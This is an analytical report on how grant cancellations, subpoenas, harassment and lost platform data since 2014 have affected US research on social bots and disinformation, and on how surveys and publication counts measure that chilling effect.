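Research on social bots remains legal in the United States, but political pressure makes it more expensive, time-consuming or dangerous, until some researchers choose another subject or leave finished work unpublished. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with the researchers and their sworn statements. It can establish that a route exists, but not how many researchers have been affected.

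### Cancelled grants and the risk of cancellation

When a grant ends early, junior staff usually suffer first. Kate Starbird of the University of Washington said that most of her group's funding went to paying PhD students (interview in Hernandez, 2025, *What NSF funding cuts could mean for misinformation research at UW*). Briony Swire-Thompson had not expected to lose her NIH grant, because she studied false claims about cancer, not political ones. Science reported that she could not hire postdocs, research assistants or PhD students after the cancellation.

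A project could lose its grant despite good scientific reviews. Federal records show that DOGE initiated grant terminations across NSF and indicate that the White House also flagged awards to cut, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026).

The risk of cancellation can change research even if the grant survives. Suppose a grant has a 20% chance of cancellation each year. The chance that a three-year study reaches its end is

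$$(1 - 0.2)^3 = 0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

If a study had a 20% chance of being cancelled each year, a one-year study would have an 80% chance of finishing, a four-year study 41% and a five-year study 33%. The 20% is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year. It also treats a cancellation in the last month as a total loss, although the researchers might still get a paper out of the work. But researchers who face such a risk and need results have a reason to plan short studies. That is a particular problem for bot research, because following a network from one presidential election to the next takes four years.

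### Legal bills and records requests

A subpoena is expensive to answer even if it uncovers nothing. Some researchers had to produce emails going back to 2015, according to AFP's *Disinformation researchers lament 'chilling' US legal campaign* (2023). Someone has to find those emails and lawyers have to read them, which large universities can afford more easily than small ones. DiResta told Chopra and Pigman (2024), in *US disinformation researcher laments 'incredible witch hunt'*, that institutions with fewer resources might comply as quickly as possible.

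In *A Battle for Better Information*, Starbird (2023) wrote that her team had lost time defending itself and had for a while stopped posting on social media and declined interviews. An unnamed researcher told AFP that work had "all but stopped for most people". But Starbird reported that dozens of students and staff at her centre were carrying on.

The Indiana group that had built Truthy became a target again in 2025. In late January, the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal organisation, demanded ten categories of records from the university. It also sent demands to four other universities, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The Indiana researchers said publicly that they did not work with governments or platforms on moderation decisions and did not target any political group.

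Public records laws let citizens check what public universities do, and in the Truthy affair a request produced revealing emails. Answering a request takes the same work whatever the requester's motive. Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina, testified to the House investigation in 2023 and did not hear from Congress again. But requests from journalists and private citizens continued to take up his group's time, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack* (2023).

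### How universities responded

Whether a researcher can withstand a lawsuit depends heavily on the university, which decides whether to pay for lawyers, renew contracts and look for new funding. Jackson (2024), in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, interviewed researchers and funders just after news broke that Stanford was shrinking the Observatory. He learned that some academics had decided not to publish completed work because their universities had said they might not be able to help with legal costs.

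Only a dozen or so prominent researchers had been named in lawsuits, but Jackson found that the threat of a lawsuit was often enough to deter researchers. A professor who might have to pay for a defence personally takes a large risk by publishing one paper, even if a suit would eventually fail. Foundations created a fund for free legal help in response. Most of the researchers who contacted it wanted advice about threats, and a smaller number had been sued.

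Universities reacted differently. DiResta said in 2024 that Stanford had decided to stop its rapid research on elections and had not renewed many of the group's contracts "for funding reasons". The University of Washington's centre continued to analyse rumours as they spread but stopped reporting them to platforms. Clemson instead matched a $3.8 million grant from the Knight Foundation, a journalism charity, and its Media Forensics Hub added four faculty members.

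Administrators have a better defence than Jackson allows when he says that Stanford gave in to bullies who would only come back for more. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* quotes a Washington Post report that legislators were threatening to cut federal funding to universities that studied propaganda. An administrator therefore had to weigh a group of eight people against money that other departments relied on. University caution is also hard to separate from pressure on funding, since fear of losing federal money can cause the caution.

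### Harassment and fewer newcomers

A university can pay a researcher's legal bills but can do little about threats from strangers. DiResta said people had harassed Stanford students and published their private information. Starbird told the House Judiciary Committee that she had no children, and added, "If I did, I would no longer be doing this work." She said her students were worried too.

Pressure can lead students to choose another subject. Dannagal Young of the University of Delaware told Times Higher Education that graduate students in her department had seen what others went through and were deciding to work on something else. This loss is hard to document because a student who never enters the field leaves no record of a cancelled grant or withdrawn paper.

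In her 2025 interview, Starbird said that PhD students and junior scholars should avoid attention and do their work, while tenured professors, who are hard to dismiss, should speak out. Some young researchers may leave the country instead of the field. Starbird said that at a conference in Japan that month, scientists from other countries talked about creating fellowships and jobs for them.

### Platforms and researchers stop talking

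Starbird told Times Higher Education that by December 2023 political pressure had "frozen communications between researchers and platforms" because neither side felt comfortable talking to the other. Federal agencies and the large social media companies also stopped meeting about foreign election interference for several months, according to Jackson.

The Stanford group could study many covert networks only because platforms gave it the posts of accounts they had removed. Without this data, outsiders can examine only accounts that are still online or that they happened to save before they were removed.

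Some critics would call the end of this cooperation a success. Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, said that nobody would object to an academic studying disinformation, but he objected to projects meant to combat it "in alliance with the government and corporate offices". By that standard, the Washington centre stopped the objectionable work and kept the research. But House investigators did not limit themselves to such projects, since they also subpoenaed researchers who had taken no part in the Election Integrity Partnership.

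### New names for the same work

Researchers can also try to describe their work in ways that attract less hostility. Mike Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose project Course Correct had drawn a subpoena, said in 2023 that the project was now called Chime. He thought the new name described the work better and hoped it would make people less likely to misrepresent it. The Indiana group had dropped the name Truthy seven years earlier.

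Researchers can rename a project without changing its content. But renaming can have a larger effect if they have to guess which subjects are safe, as they did in 2025 when NSF told them there was no list of forbidden words. Someone who removes "misinformation" from a proposal may also drop the part of the study that the word described. Renaming also makes any decline in research harder to measure, because a search for the old terms will miss projects that continue under new ones.

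### How a threat can be enough

The clearest evidence that a threat can change behaviour comes from a lawsuit over the State Department's visa policy. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Several noncitizens described in sworn statements what they had stopped doing, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts their evidence in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

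One anonymous member skipped the coalition's 2025 meeting in Berlin for fear of being refused re-entry to the United States, and now helps with its advocacy only behind the scenes. Emma Briant, a British visiting professor at Notre Dame, said she censored herself in her writing and public speaking. Other members would not put their names to the coalition's report on the state of the field. The coalition suspended its events in the United States and split its annual meeting in two so that nobody had to cross a border, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

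The government dismissed these fears as "ipse dixit anxiety", meaning that they rested only on the members' word. Judge James Boasberg disagreed. The State Department had already acted against the leaders of two of the coalition's member organisations, Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford, and had said it was ready to add more names. On 14 July 2026 Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably discriminates by viewpoint. The plaintiffs have asked him to clarify the order, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

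The members who testified wanted the policy stopped, and Boasberg's findings are preliminary. Still, their reaction is easy to understand, because if a paper leads to deportation, its author bears nearly all of the loss, while all its readers share the benefit. Even a small risk of deportation can therefore be a good reason not to publish.

### Are funders or universities the main problem?

Jackson had earlier reported researchers' fears that the field was in danger because technology companies were cutting costs and foundations and governments were reluctant to court political controversy. The people he interviewed in 2024 said that foundations had been more dependable than expected, but that universities were the weak point, and that some would not even raise money for the work. He also found that some government funders had been frightened off. In 2023, NIH halted a planned $150 million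 research programme on health communication, and some people blamed political pressure.

His conclusion warrants some caution because he did not say how many people he interviewed, and the interviewees included funders, who had a reason to present themselves as steadfast. He was also writing ten months before NSF began its mass cancellations.

Starbird's career suggests that federal money matters more than his account implies. She has said NSF paid for about 90% of her early research. Her colleague Emma Spiro has published a list of grants that includes two NSF awards they shared, $515,046 from 2014 for detecting misinformation during crises and $494,188 from 2017 for tracking how rumours change. It also lists current support for their centre, including $3 million from the Knight Foundation for 2026 to 2029 and $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation for 2025 to 2027.

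These accounts are compatible if the main obstacle depends on the date and the researcher's career stage. In 2024, most federal grants were still in place, so whether work continued could depend on a university's willingness to defend its staff. From April 2025, the loss of federal money was a more direct threat. An established centre can replace some of that money with foundation grants, but a young researcher without a reputation probably has fewer alternatives to NSF's open competitions.

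### The end of free Twitter data

Bot researchers lost much of their data for reasons that had little to do with Congress. Twitter had opened its API to the public in 2006, a policy that Bastos calls generous in *Accountable Social Platforms*. By early 2023, many users could download up to two million tweets a month for free, and academic institutions could also search the entire archive, according to Michigan Public (2023).

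On 2 February 2023, just over three months after Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that free access to its API would end a week later. Popular Science's *Twitter's latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts* described the plan as Musk's latest attempt to fix the platform's bot problem. Later that year, researchers had to pay $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Varol and colleagues had collected up to 300 tweets by or about each of the 14 million accounts they scored. At 300 tweets per account, the monthly allowance would cover about 33 accounts.

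The change soon crippled Botometer. Its lead developer, Kai-Cheng Yang, said in Tech Policy Press' *Twitter API changes set to disrupt public interest research* that any charge, however low, would "destroy our current model" of offering the tool for free. Botometer's website, quoted in *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023), warned that the tool would probably stop working soon and that any new version would do less. By the end of the year, a researcher told the Columbia Journalism Review that it was "effectively defunct". The Observatory on Social Media now runs a version called Botometer X, which cannot assess newer accounts because it relies on scores calculated from data collected before the cutoff.

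The price change looks mainly commercial. It applied to every user of the API and hampered studies of how people express joy as much as studies of hate speech. Reddit also restricted its free data that year. Musk was openly hostile to disinformation research, so he may have welcomed the damage to it, but none of these accounts contains evidence that he ended free access to cause that damage.

A judge found that X's July 2023 lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate was meant to punish criticism. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research then surveyed 167 researchers affected by X's new rules, and about half were worried about legal action if they continued to study the platform. They reported that more than 100 projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. Price and fear both contributed to these losses, so not all of them should be attributed to political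 pressure.

### Why Meta closed CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, never let researchers download data in bulk as easily as Twitter did. Meta was already winding it down by February 2023, according to Michigan Public. In August 2024 Meta shut it down and directed researchers to a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which academics and nonprofit groups must apply to use. Meta said it wanted to focus on the new tool, which was also designed to meet new legal requirements for sharing data.

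The House investigation is an unlikely cause, because Meta had begun winding down CrowdTangle before the investigation of researchers got far. Meta may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment. Journalists had used CrowdTangle to show which political pages attracted the most attention on Facebook, and Meta had objected that the results were misleading. That motive would be political in a sense, but Meta would have been protecting its own reputation rather than trying to please the researchers' critics.

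### Which bot research is most exposed?

No study has compared the risks for different kinds of bot research, so any ranking is an inference from individual cases. Live monitoring of American elections appears the most exposed to pressure. It deals with domestic politics, produces findings while the candidates are still competing, and is most useful when people act on those findings quickly. Stanford gave up this work but kept its research on child safety. Any project that sends reports to platforms runs a similar risk, because the reports can become evidence in a lawsuit.

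Research on foreign operations and fraud is probably safer from political attack, since few American politicians want to defend a Russian network or a cryptocurrency scam. That fits what happened at Clemson, where Linvill described much of his group's work as "more apolitical" and the group grew while Stanford's shrank. But a foreign subject did not protect the Pentagon's studies of influence campaigns or the NSF grant for helping people in China get around censorship.

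Simulation gives critics the least to attack. According to Just Security, the Indiana group builds models in which simulated users share posts and fake accounts try to manipulate those users. These models can run without a platform's data and do not label any real person as a bot. The researchers can still be vulnerable because of their other work. The Alliance Defending Freedom aimed its demand for records at the whole Indiana observatory, including the people who run its simulations.

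## How large is the chilling effect?

Nobody has measured the chilling effect on social bot research. In surveys of scientists in other fields, about half said they had changed the wording of their grant proposals under political pressure, and between a sixth and a little over a third said they had given up a topic. The best-designed study of what researchers wrote covers economists, and it found that the share of papers using politically sensitive words fell by nearly three percentage points.

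### What would count as evidence

Evidence of a chilling effect must show that researchers proposed, did or published something different from what they would have without the pressure. Neither fear nor a fall in the number of papers is enough on its own. A cancelled grant is a direct loss, and the chilling effect begins when the scientist or her colleagues change their plans to avoid another cancellation. *From anecdote to evidence* (2026), a study of public health research by the campaign group Defend Research, notes that self-censorship "leaves little public trace".

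Researchers can testify about what they gave up and why, as the noncitizens who challenged the State Department's visa policy did. But these witnesses are self-selected, and those who sue have a stake in the outcome. Surveys reach more people, but the angriest may be more likely to respond and the most frightened may not respond. Surveys also tend to miss people who have already left the field.

Publication counts do not rely on anyone's memory, but they lag by years. A grant awarded in 2022 might pay for data collection in 2023 and 2024 and lead to papers in 2026. Many papers could therefore still appear in 2026 even if few new projects were starting. Counts also combine the effects of fear, lost grants and lost platform data.

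### The scientists attacked in 2003

The closest precedent for the Truthy affair began in July 2003, when Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. He lost by two votes. In October, a congressional aide mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly for research on sex and drug use. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobby group, later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed the grants, defended them all and withdrew no money, so losing a grant cannot explain the scientists' later behaviour.

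Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of these scientists two to three years later for *The Chilling Effect*. She then surveyed all 162, and 82 responded. Of those, 51% had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later proposals. Another 7% had reframed their studies, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences, and 17% had dropped a study or decided not to renew one. Kempner writes in the abstract that a quarter eliminated entire topics, but that figure includes the 7% who reframed their work.

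Most of the scientists thought the wording changes were cosmetic. One described sex workers as "women at risk" and went on studying them, and NIH staff often recommended such edits. All but eight of the 82 had already applied to NIH for another grant. The controversy had a larger effect on a few careers. Two scientists moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

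The attack also made some scientists more determined. One in ten felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But Kempner found that even the scientists who said the attack had strengthened their commitment were censoring themselves, so public defiance is poor evidence that a scientist's behavior hasn't changed.

Of the 162 scientists asked to take the survey, 82 answered, and about 14 of those had dropped a study. The share among all 162 could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 80 had dropped one, to 58%, if all of them had. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but it is unclear whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Three people refused to take part because they feared a subpoena, while eight were enthusiastic.

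Kempner acknowledged that her study could not show that the controversy caused the changes. The scientists were recalling events from years earlier, and she had no comparable group of scientists who were not on the list.

### Kempner's categories applied to Truthy

Truthy was in a similar position after 2014, because politicians had attacked its grant but NSF apparently did not withdraw it. The team's later changes fit Kempner's categories fairly well, although each has another possible explanation.

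| Kempner's category | What the Truthy team did | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removed words | Dropped the name Truthy in 2016 | Two members had called the project an "observatory" in 2013 |
| Reframed the work | Said in 2014 that it was "no longer focusing on" news, politics and social movements | The focus may have shifted before the attack |
| Dropped a topic | Took down its web pages on political hashtags | The pages used old data, and a redesign was under way |
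| Became more committed | Published a long rebuttal and planned to study how the Free Beacon's story had spread | Anyone accused in public has reason to respond |

The evidence is best for changes in how the team presented its work, given when its websites changed and why it said it merged its two sites. There is much less reason to think the team abandoned its research, since it went on to develop Botometer and maintained it for years.

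The group released its first public bot detector in 2014, so it had probably started working on scoring accounts before the Free Beacon's article appeared in late August. That makes it less likely that the group moved from classifying political memes to scoring accounts to avoid political attacks, although a bot score has no obvious connection to a party. Drafts of later grant proposals, or a list of projects the team considered and rejected, would be much better evidence than the website. But evidence from one team could not establish how other bot researchers reacted.

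### Surveys since 2025

Researchers at SciOPS, a survey panel run from Arizona State University, have asked questions similar to Kempner's. The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, written by two of the researchers and republished in June 2026, describes the answers of 280 scientists at 131 universities, in fields ranging from biology to computer science. The scientists reported what they had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers.

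SciOPS reports that 55% of respondents had reviewed or changed keywords in proposals. Almost half had reframed research topics, and 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public. More than a third had abandoned plans to study at least one topic. Most had not changed how hard they tried to win federal money.

The 55% is close to Kempner's 51%, even though her respondents had all been named in a political attack and these scientists were a sample of the profession. The share who gave up topics was about twice that in Kempner's survey. That could be because the threat was more serious. NIH cancelled none of the disputed grants in 2003, whereas NIH and NSF cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants in 2025. But the two surveys worded their questions differently, so the comparison is rough.

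Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield (2026) surveyed a much larger sample of 4,003 American researchers in the autumn of 2025 for *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*. Eight per cent had lost a federal grant that year. Twenty per cent had avoided certain topics in the previous five years because of state laws or policies. The figure was 29% in the 21 states that had restricted teaching on subjects such as race and gender.

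The difference between states allows an estimate of the laws' own effect. If 40% of respondents worked in those 21 states, which is close to the states' share of the US population, then about 14% of respondents elsewhere must also have said they had avoided topics because of state policy. The laws would then account for roughly 15 of the 29 percentage points. The rest might reflect other state policies, earlier jobs in a different state or a general sense of threat.

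Political scientists are closer to the study of influence operations. Times Higher Education reported on a poll of 760 of them by the research group Bright Line Watch in late April 2025, shortly after NSF began cancelling misinformation grants. A fifth were avoiding certain research topics, and more than half were avoiding social media and other public comment. Non-US citizens were more cautious, with 78% staying off social media.

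| Survey | Respondents | Changed wording | Avoided or gave up a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner | 82 scientists whose NIH grants critics attacked in 2003 | 51% | 17% |
| SciOPS | 280 scientists in several fields | 55% | more than a third |
| Bright Line Watch, in Times Higher Education | 760 political scientists | not given | a fifth |
| Ruediger and colleagues | 4,003 researchers in all fields | not given | 20%, because of state policy |

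None of these surveys has separate results for people who study bots. The closest is a 2025 report by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which drew on nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries. According to CAAD's summary, *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, 85% called a lack of resources their biggest challenge, 60% struggled to get data, and nearly 70% had faced threats to their safety because of their work. The summary does not include how many changed their plans because of these problems.

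Some of the caution is also older than the current administration. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reviews earlier surveys in which many academics said they were willing to discriminate against conservatives in hiring, grants and publication. Right-leaning academics censored themselves more than left-leaning ones. A 2026 survey that asked only whether people held back would count this kind of self-censorship too. SciOPS reduced this overcounting by asking about actions since January 2025, but it could not measure how many of the same people would have dropped a topic in an ordinary year.

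### University posts about disinformation

Shultz (2025), in *The Global Decline of Research Communications in the Disinformation Field*, studied behaviour instead of asking people about it. He collected 507 posts on X from universities and academic journals between 27 June 2024 and 30 June 2025, all containing words such as "disinformation", "propaganda" or "content moderation". He left out institutions that study only disinformation, such as the Stanford Internet Observatory, so his results concern how universities with broader interests publicise this work.

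Shultz used a regression that allowed the number of daily posts to change abruptly on election day, 5 November 2024, and to follow a different trend afterwards. Posting by American universities fell immediately to between 17% and 23% of its previous level. Posting by journals and foreign universities declined much less. Posts by the same kinds of institutions about cancer, diabetes and similar subjects did not show a lasting fall, so the universities had not simply stopped using X.

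The drop is striking, but Shultz's explanation for it is doubtful. Universities have reason to promote research on election falsehoods more before an election than after it, and this is truer of American universities than foreign ones. Posts about cancer are a poor check because they don't follow the electoral calendar. Repeating the analysis around earlier presidential elections would show how large a drop is normal.

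The sample is also small, with 63 posts from public universities in the United States, or about one every six days. The drop came more than five months before NSF published its rule on misinformation research, so any chilling effect would have come from what universities expected Trump to do. Even if Shultz is right about the cause, the universities might have stopped advertising the research while their staff continued it.

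### What counts of grants and papers can hide

The attack on Truthy did not stop NSF from funding related work. Indicator counted 419 NSF grants from 2015 to 2024 that mentioned misinformation or disinformation, up from 50 in the previous decade. Awards peaked during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they might well have declined afterwards even without political pressure.

The number of publications also grew. *Unravelling Misinformation in Politics* (2025) reports increasing attention to the subject over 25 years in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. Vorontsova et al. (2026) analysed 7,973 publications on propaganda from 2000 to 2026 and also found steady growth. These counts are good evidence against a collapse after 2014 but weak evidence about 2025, because many of the latest papers came from projects that began before Trump returned to office.

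Such counts also miss researchers who rename their work. Gulfshore Business' *In a hyperpolarized climate, some US researchers are abandoning the label "disinformation"* describes scholars who now prefer more neutral or technical terms.

Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, found how large this error can be. In March 2025, NIH told its staff to have language about diversity removed from some continuing grants before releasing the next payment. NIH uses software to sort grants into subject categories by their text. The researchers followed projects that had been in the category for racial and ethnic minority health research. Of the projects whose summaries stayed the same, 99.4% remained in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a minority group, although these projects kept their funding.

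Anyone relying on NIH's categories would have seen a steep decline in this research and might have wrongly blamed cancelled grants or frightened scientists. But the changes may have gone beyond wording. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects whose summaries had dropped the name of a group, and found that 49 had recast aims concerning that group. Xie and colleagues could not tell whether the research itself had changed, or who had made each edit. NIH had demanded many of the edits, so they do not measure self-censorship.

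### The economists' papers

The strongest evidence of self-censorship since 2025 comes from economics. In early 2025, the press published a list of words that federal agencies were reportedly flagging in research documents, including "women", "equity" and "climate crisis". *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) starts from this list and covers 28,081 economics papers released since 2020. Economists often post papers before peer review, so these papers can show a change much sooner than journals can.

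One study divided American universities into two groups by how much of their research money came from the federal government, then compared how often each group's papers used flagged words when discussing gender, race or the environment. The two groups followed similar trends before 2025. Afterwards, the share of papers with such wording fell by 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. About 11% of all the papers used flagged words this way, so the drop equals roughly a quarter of them.

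The American universities that depended more on federal money also showed a decline of 3 points relative to British ones, although this result was less certain. The less dependent American universities showed no change relative to British ones. This pattern would be expected if dependence on federal money made economists more cautious.

Lost grants probably don't explain the decline. Few economics papers acknowledge federal funding, and the decline remained when the researchers excluded those that did. It also remained when they allowed for universities' own changes to diversity policies. They concluded that self-censorship was a better explanation.

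The evidence that economists abandoned topics is weaker. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, but that part was not statistically significant on its own. Economists at the more dependent universities used fewer flagged words related to the environment but wrote about the topic roughly as often as before. The overall result also depends on how the researchers classified papers. When they grouped authors by their own university instead of by where most of the team worked, the difference between the two groups of American universities shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer significant.

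The comparison could understate the total effect because it would miss any caution that spread equally to both groups. The effect might be larger in bot research than in economics, because some leading bot research groups have relied heavily on federal money. But it might also be smaller, since bot researchers can describe much of their work as computer security.

### People who kept working

Political attacks don't always silence their targets. *Attacks Against Journalists in Brazil* (2024), by João Ozawa and four colleagues, examined 901 attacks during the first two years of Jair Bolsonaro's presidency and 20,998 news items from four outlets. The researchers found no effect of the attacks on the amount of Bolsonaro coverage, though they had expected that the attacks might reduce it. Coverage increased when Bolsonaro's circle posted more propaganda.

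The researchers also interviewed 18 journalists whom Bolsonaro or his allies had attacked personally. According to LatAm Journalism Review's *Brazilian journalists did not back down in the face of Bolsonaro's attacks*, several said the attacks had given them "gás", or fuel. Ozawa and his colleagues call this a catalysing effect, meaning that the journalists persisted despite threats, not necessarily that they published more.

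This seriously challenges the assumption that hostility produces silence, because the researchers examined what the outlets published as well as how the journalists felt. The interviews are less conclusive because 62 of the 80 journalists the researchers contacted did not take part, possibly including some of the most discouraged. The study also measured the volume of coverage but not its content, so it could not detect whether reporters had moved to safer stories about the president.

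Scientists can quietly change subjects more easily than a news outlet can stop covering the president. They also need new grants every few years, often from the government that is attacking them. Tenured professors with private funding are in a position more like that of the journalists, who said that support from colleagues had been crucial.

Legal threats do not always work either. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) ran a pilot survey of journalists and computer security researchers, who often publish findings that companies would rather keep quiet. Half had received at least one legal threat. Despite such threats, most did not retract or change their work. But this result covers only work already under way or finished, and a threat may have more influence on someone deciding whether to begin.

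Bot research also continued despite the attacks. Most of the 911 publications that Yang, Varol and colleagues counted in 2023 appeared after the attack on Truthy, and researchers released new detectors and studies in 2026. The Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024) described misinformation research as having "exploded", even after two years of subpoenas and lawsuits. The attacks could still have slowed the field's growth, particularly since Russian interference in the 2016 election created so much demand for this research that the field could have grown despite them.

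### A comparison for bot research

Bot researchers could adapt the economists' method by comparing American output with output elsewhere. Suppose American researchers published 100 papers on bots in the year before the pressure began and 70 in a later year. Over the same period, the number elsewhere fell from 100 to 85. If both groups lost the same platform data, the fall elsewhere is an estimate of how much American research would have declined anyway:

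$$(70 - 100) - (85 - 100) = -15$$

The pressure would then account for 15 of the 30 lost American papers. Without it, American researchers would have published 85 papers, so they lost about 18% of their expected output. The 15 include papers lost because the government cancelled grants and papers that researchers chose not to write.

The estimate depends on the two groups being alike in every relevant way except the pressure. Several things could break that assumption:

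- American research may have grown faster during the pandemic and been due for a larger fall. Researchers could check this by comparing trends over several earlier years.
- The groups may not have lost the same data. European Union law requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers some access, which could help European teams more than American ones.
- The pressure may have reached other countries. HIIG's *Defending Europe’s disinformation researchers* describes a defamation suit in France and coordinated attacks on researchers in Poland. If such pressure cost the other countries five papers, they would otherwise have published 90, and the American loss would be 20 papers instead of 15.
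- American researchers may have moved abroad. If five of the 85 papers came from people who would otherwise have written them in the United States, only five papers disappeared altogether. The simple calculation would give 15, because each move lowers one count and raises the other.
- American researchers may have renamed their work. If the search missed five papers because they no longer used the word "bot", the real loss would be ten.

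Chance is another problem. If papers appear independently of one another, the uncertainty in each count is about its square root. For the difference between the two changes, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{100 + 70 + 100 + 85} \approx 19$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of about 52 papers to a gain of 22, so a difference of 15 could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many papers in each count, the estimated loss would be 150 and the interval would cover losses of 33 to 267. The field is too small to produce that many papers in a single year. Yang, Varol and colleagues found just over 200 publications on social bots worldwide in 2020, about as many as in the example.

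Researchers could combine several years or include all work on online manipulation, though a broader search would bring in projects that faced different pressures. They could also compare bot research with American studies that used the same Twitter data for uncontroversial purposes, such as tracking how people express happiness. Those studies would also have lost the data but were not under political attack. To separate the effects of fear from those of lost funding, researchers could look at Americans who studied bots but had never held a federal grant.

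A chilling effect would show up in grant proposals years before it showed up in papers. NSF generally publishes only the proposals it funds, so outsiders cannot see how many researchers stopped applying or what applicants left out. Universities keep records of their own staff's proposals, and several could compare those from before and after April 2025 without naming anyone.

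## Who still studies bots, and what would protect the work?

American universities still study bots and influence operations in late 2026, and the Knight Foundation helps fund this work at Indiana, Clemson and the University of Washington. In France, a government unit does similar work. Researchers want protection from lawsuits, cancelled grants and the loss of platform data. Their critics want limits on what researchers may do with their findings.

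### Indiana's new tools

The group that built Truthy now runs the Observatory on Social Media. In the observatory's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), executive director Caitlin Watkins describes barriers to data, "a difficult funding environment" and attacks on researchers, but writes that the observatory "continues to thrive" and credits Knight and other funders. Its members still receive some federal money. Günther Jikeli, for example, will help lead a programme on antisemitism until 2029 with $6 million from the National Endowment for the Humanities.

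The observatory's Botometer Blue works on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X that lets outsiders collect profiles and posts through its API. Unlike Botometer X, it can therefore score new accounts. Other platforms provide less data. The observatory's tool for mapping how posts spread now covers Meta's Threads, but the group warns that API limits leave reposts and replies out of the maps. Truthy's classifier depended on who retweeted or mentioned whom, so it would be hard to rebuild with Threads data.

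The group's simulations avoid this problem. The group worked with the University of Zurich and the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Southern Switzerland to release SimSoM NGen, a free program that runs these simulations and can also test moderation policies.

Filippo Menczer has also warned publicly about the next generation of bots. He, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and others wrote *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, an article in Science about AI agents that spread disinformation. The article is about harm such swarms could do and is not evidence that they have already done it.

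### Clemson's study of Storm-1516

Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub opened in 2020 with the South Carolina Research Authority as its first sponsor, according to the hub's *Funding and Partnerships* page. A Knight grant and matching money from the university total $7.6 million over four years (Clemson News' *Clemson Media Forensics Hub receives $3.8 million grant*). Clemson had the grant by mid-2024, so the money will probably run out by 2028 unless someone renews it.

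Some of the hub's work still concerns automated accounts. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) described AI-assisted accounts on X that posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos and commented on each country's politics. The researchers thought the network very likely came from China.

The hub's most ambitious recent study, *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), measured how much a Russian campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516 changed what people talked about. The campaign's operators invent a story, place it somewhere such as a fake news site, and pay influencers to spread it until ordinary users repeat it, a process researchers call narrative laundering.

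They studied 11 false stories from July 2023 to December 2024 about luxuries that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy or his wife had supposedly bought, including yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, and it is hard to discuss that story without using the word. For each story, the researchers calculated the share of X posts about the couple that contained its keywords. They did this for the four weeks before the story appeared, the week it appeared and the four weeks after, which gave them 99 observations. They then estimated

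$$y_{it} = a_i + \sum_{j=0}^{4} B_j D_{jt} + e_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the share for story $i$ in week $t$, and $a_i$ is the story's usual share before its release. $D_{jt}$ is 1 in the $j$th week after release and 0 otherwise, so $B_j$ is the average rise in that week. The last term is random error.

The researchers ran the same analysis on Google searches and on posts that implied Zelenskyy was corrupt in any way. The rises below are in percentage points.

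| Measure | Before release | Release week | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with a story's keywords | under 0.1% | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| X posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Google searches with a story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

The corruption measure shows that the stories did more than replace other accusations. It relies on a language model's labels for 40,000 randomly chosen posts. Two people checked 299 of the labels and found that the model was usually right when it marked a post as implying corruption, but missed 42% of the posts that did. The true share of posts implying corruption was therefore probably higher than 10%. Only 0.3% of the posts were fact-checks.

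Warren and colleagues calculate that the campaign made accusations of corruption more common by about 10%, in relative terms, over the full 78 weeks. The rise was 6.8 percentage points in 11 of those weeks, which averages to just under one extra accusation per hundred posts about Zelenskyy over the whole period. The researchers also suggest that Storm-1516 may have influenced 7% to 10% of the discussion of its targets throughout the period, if its other stories did as well as the 11 they studied. That is speculative, since those 11 were only 17% of its known output.

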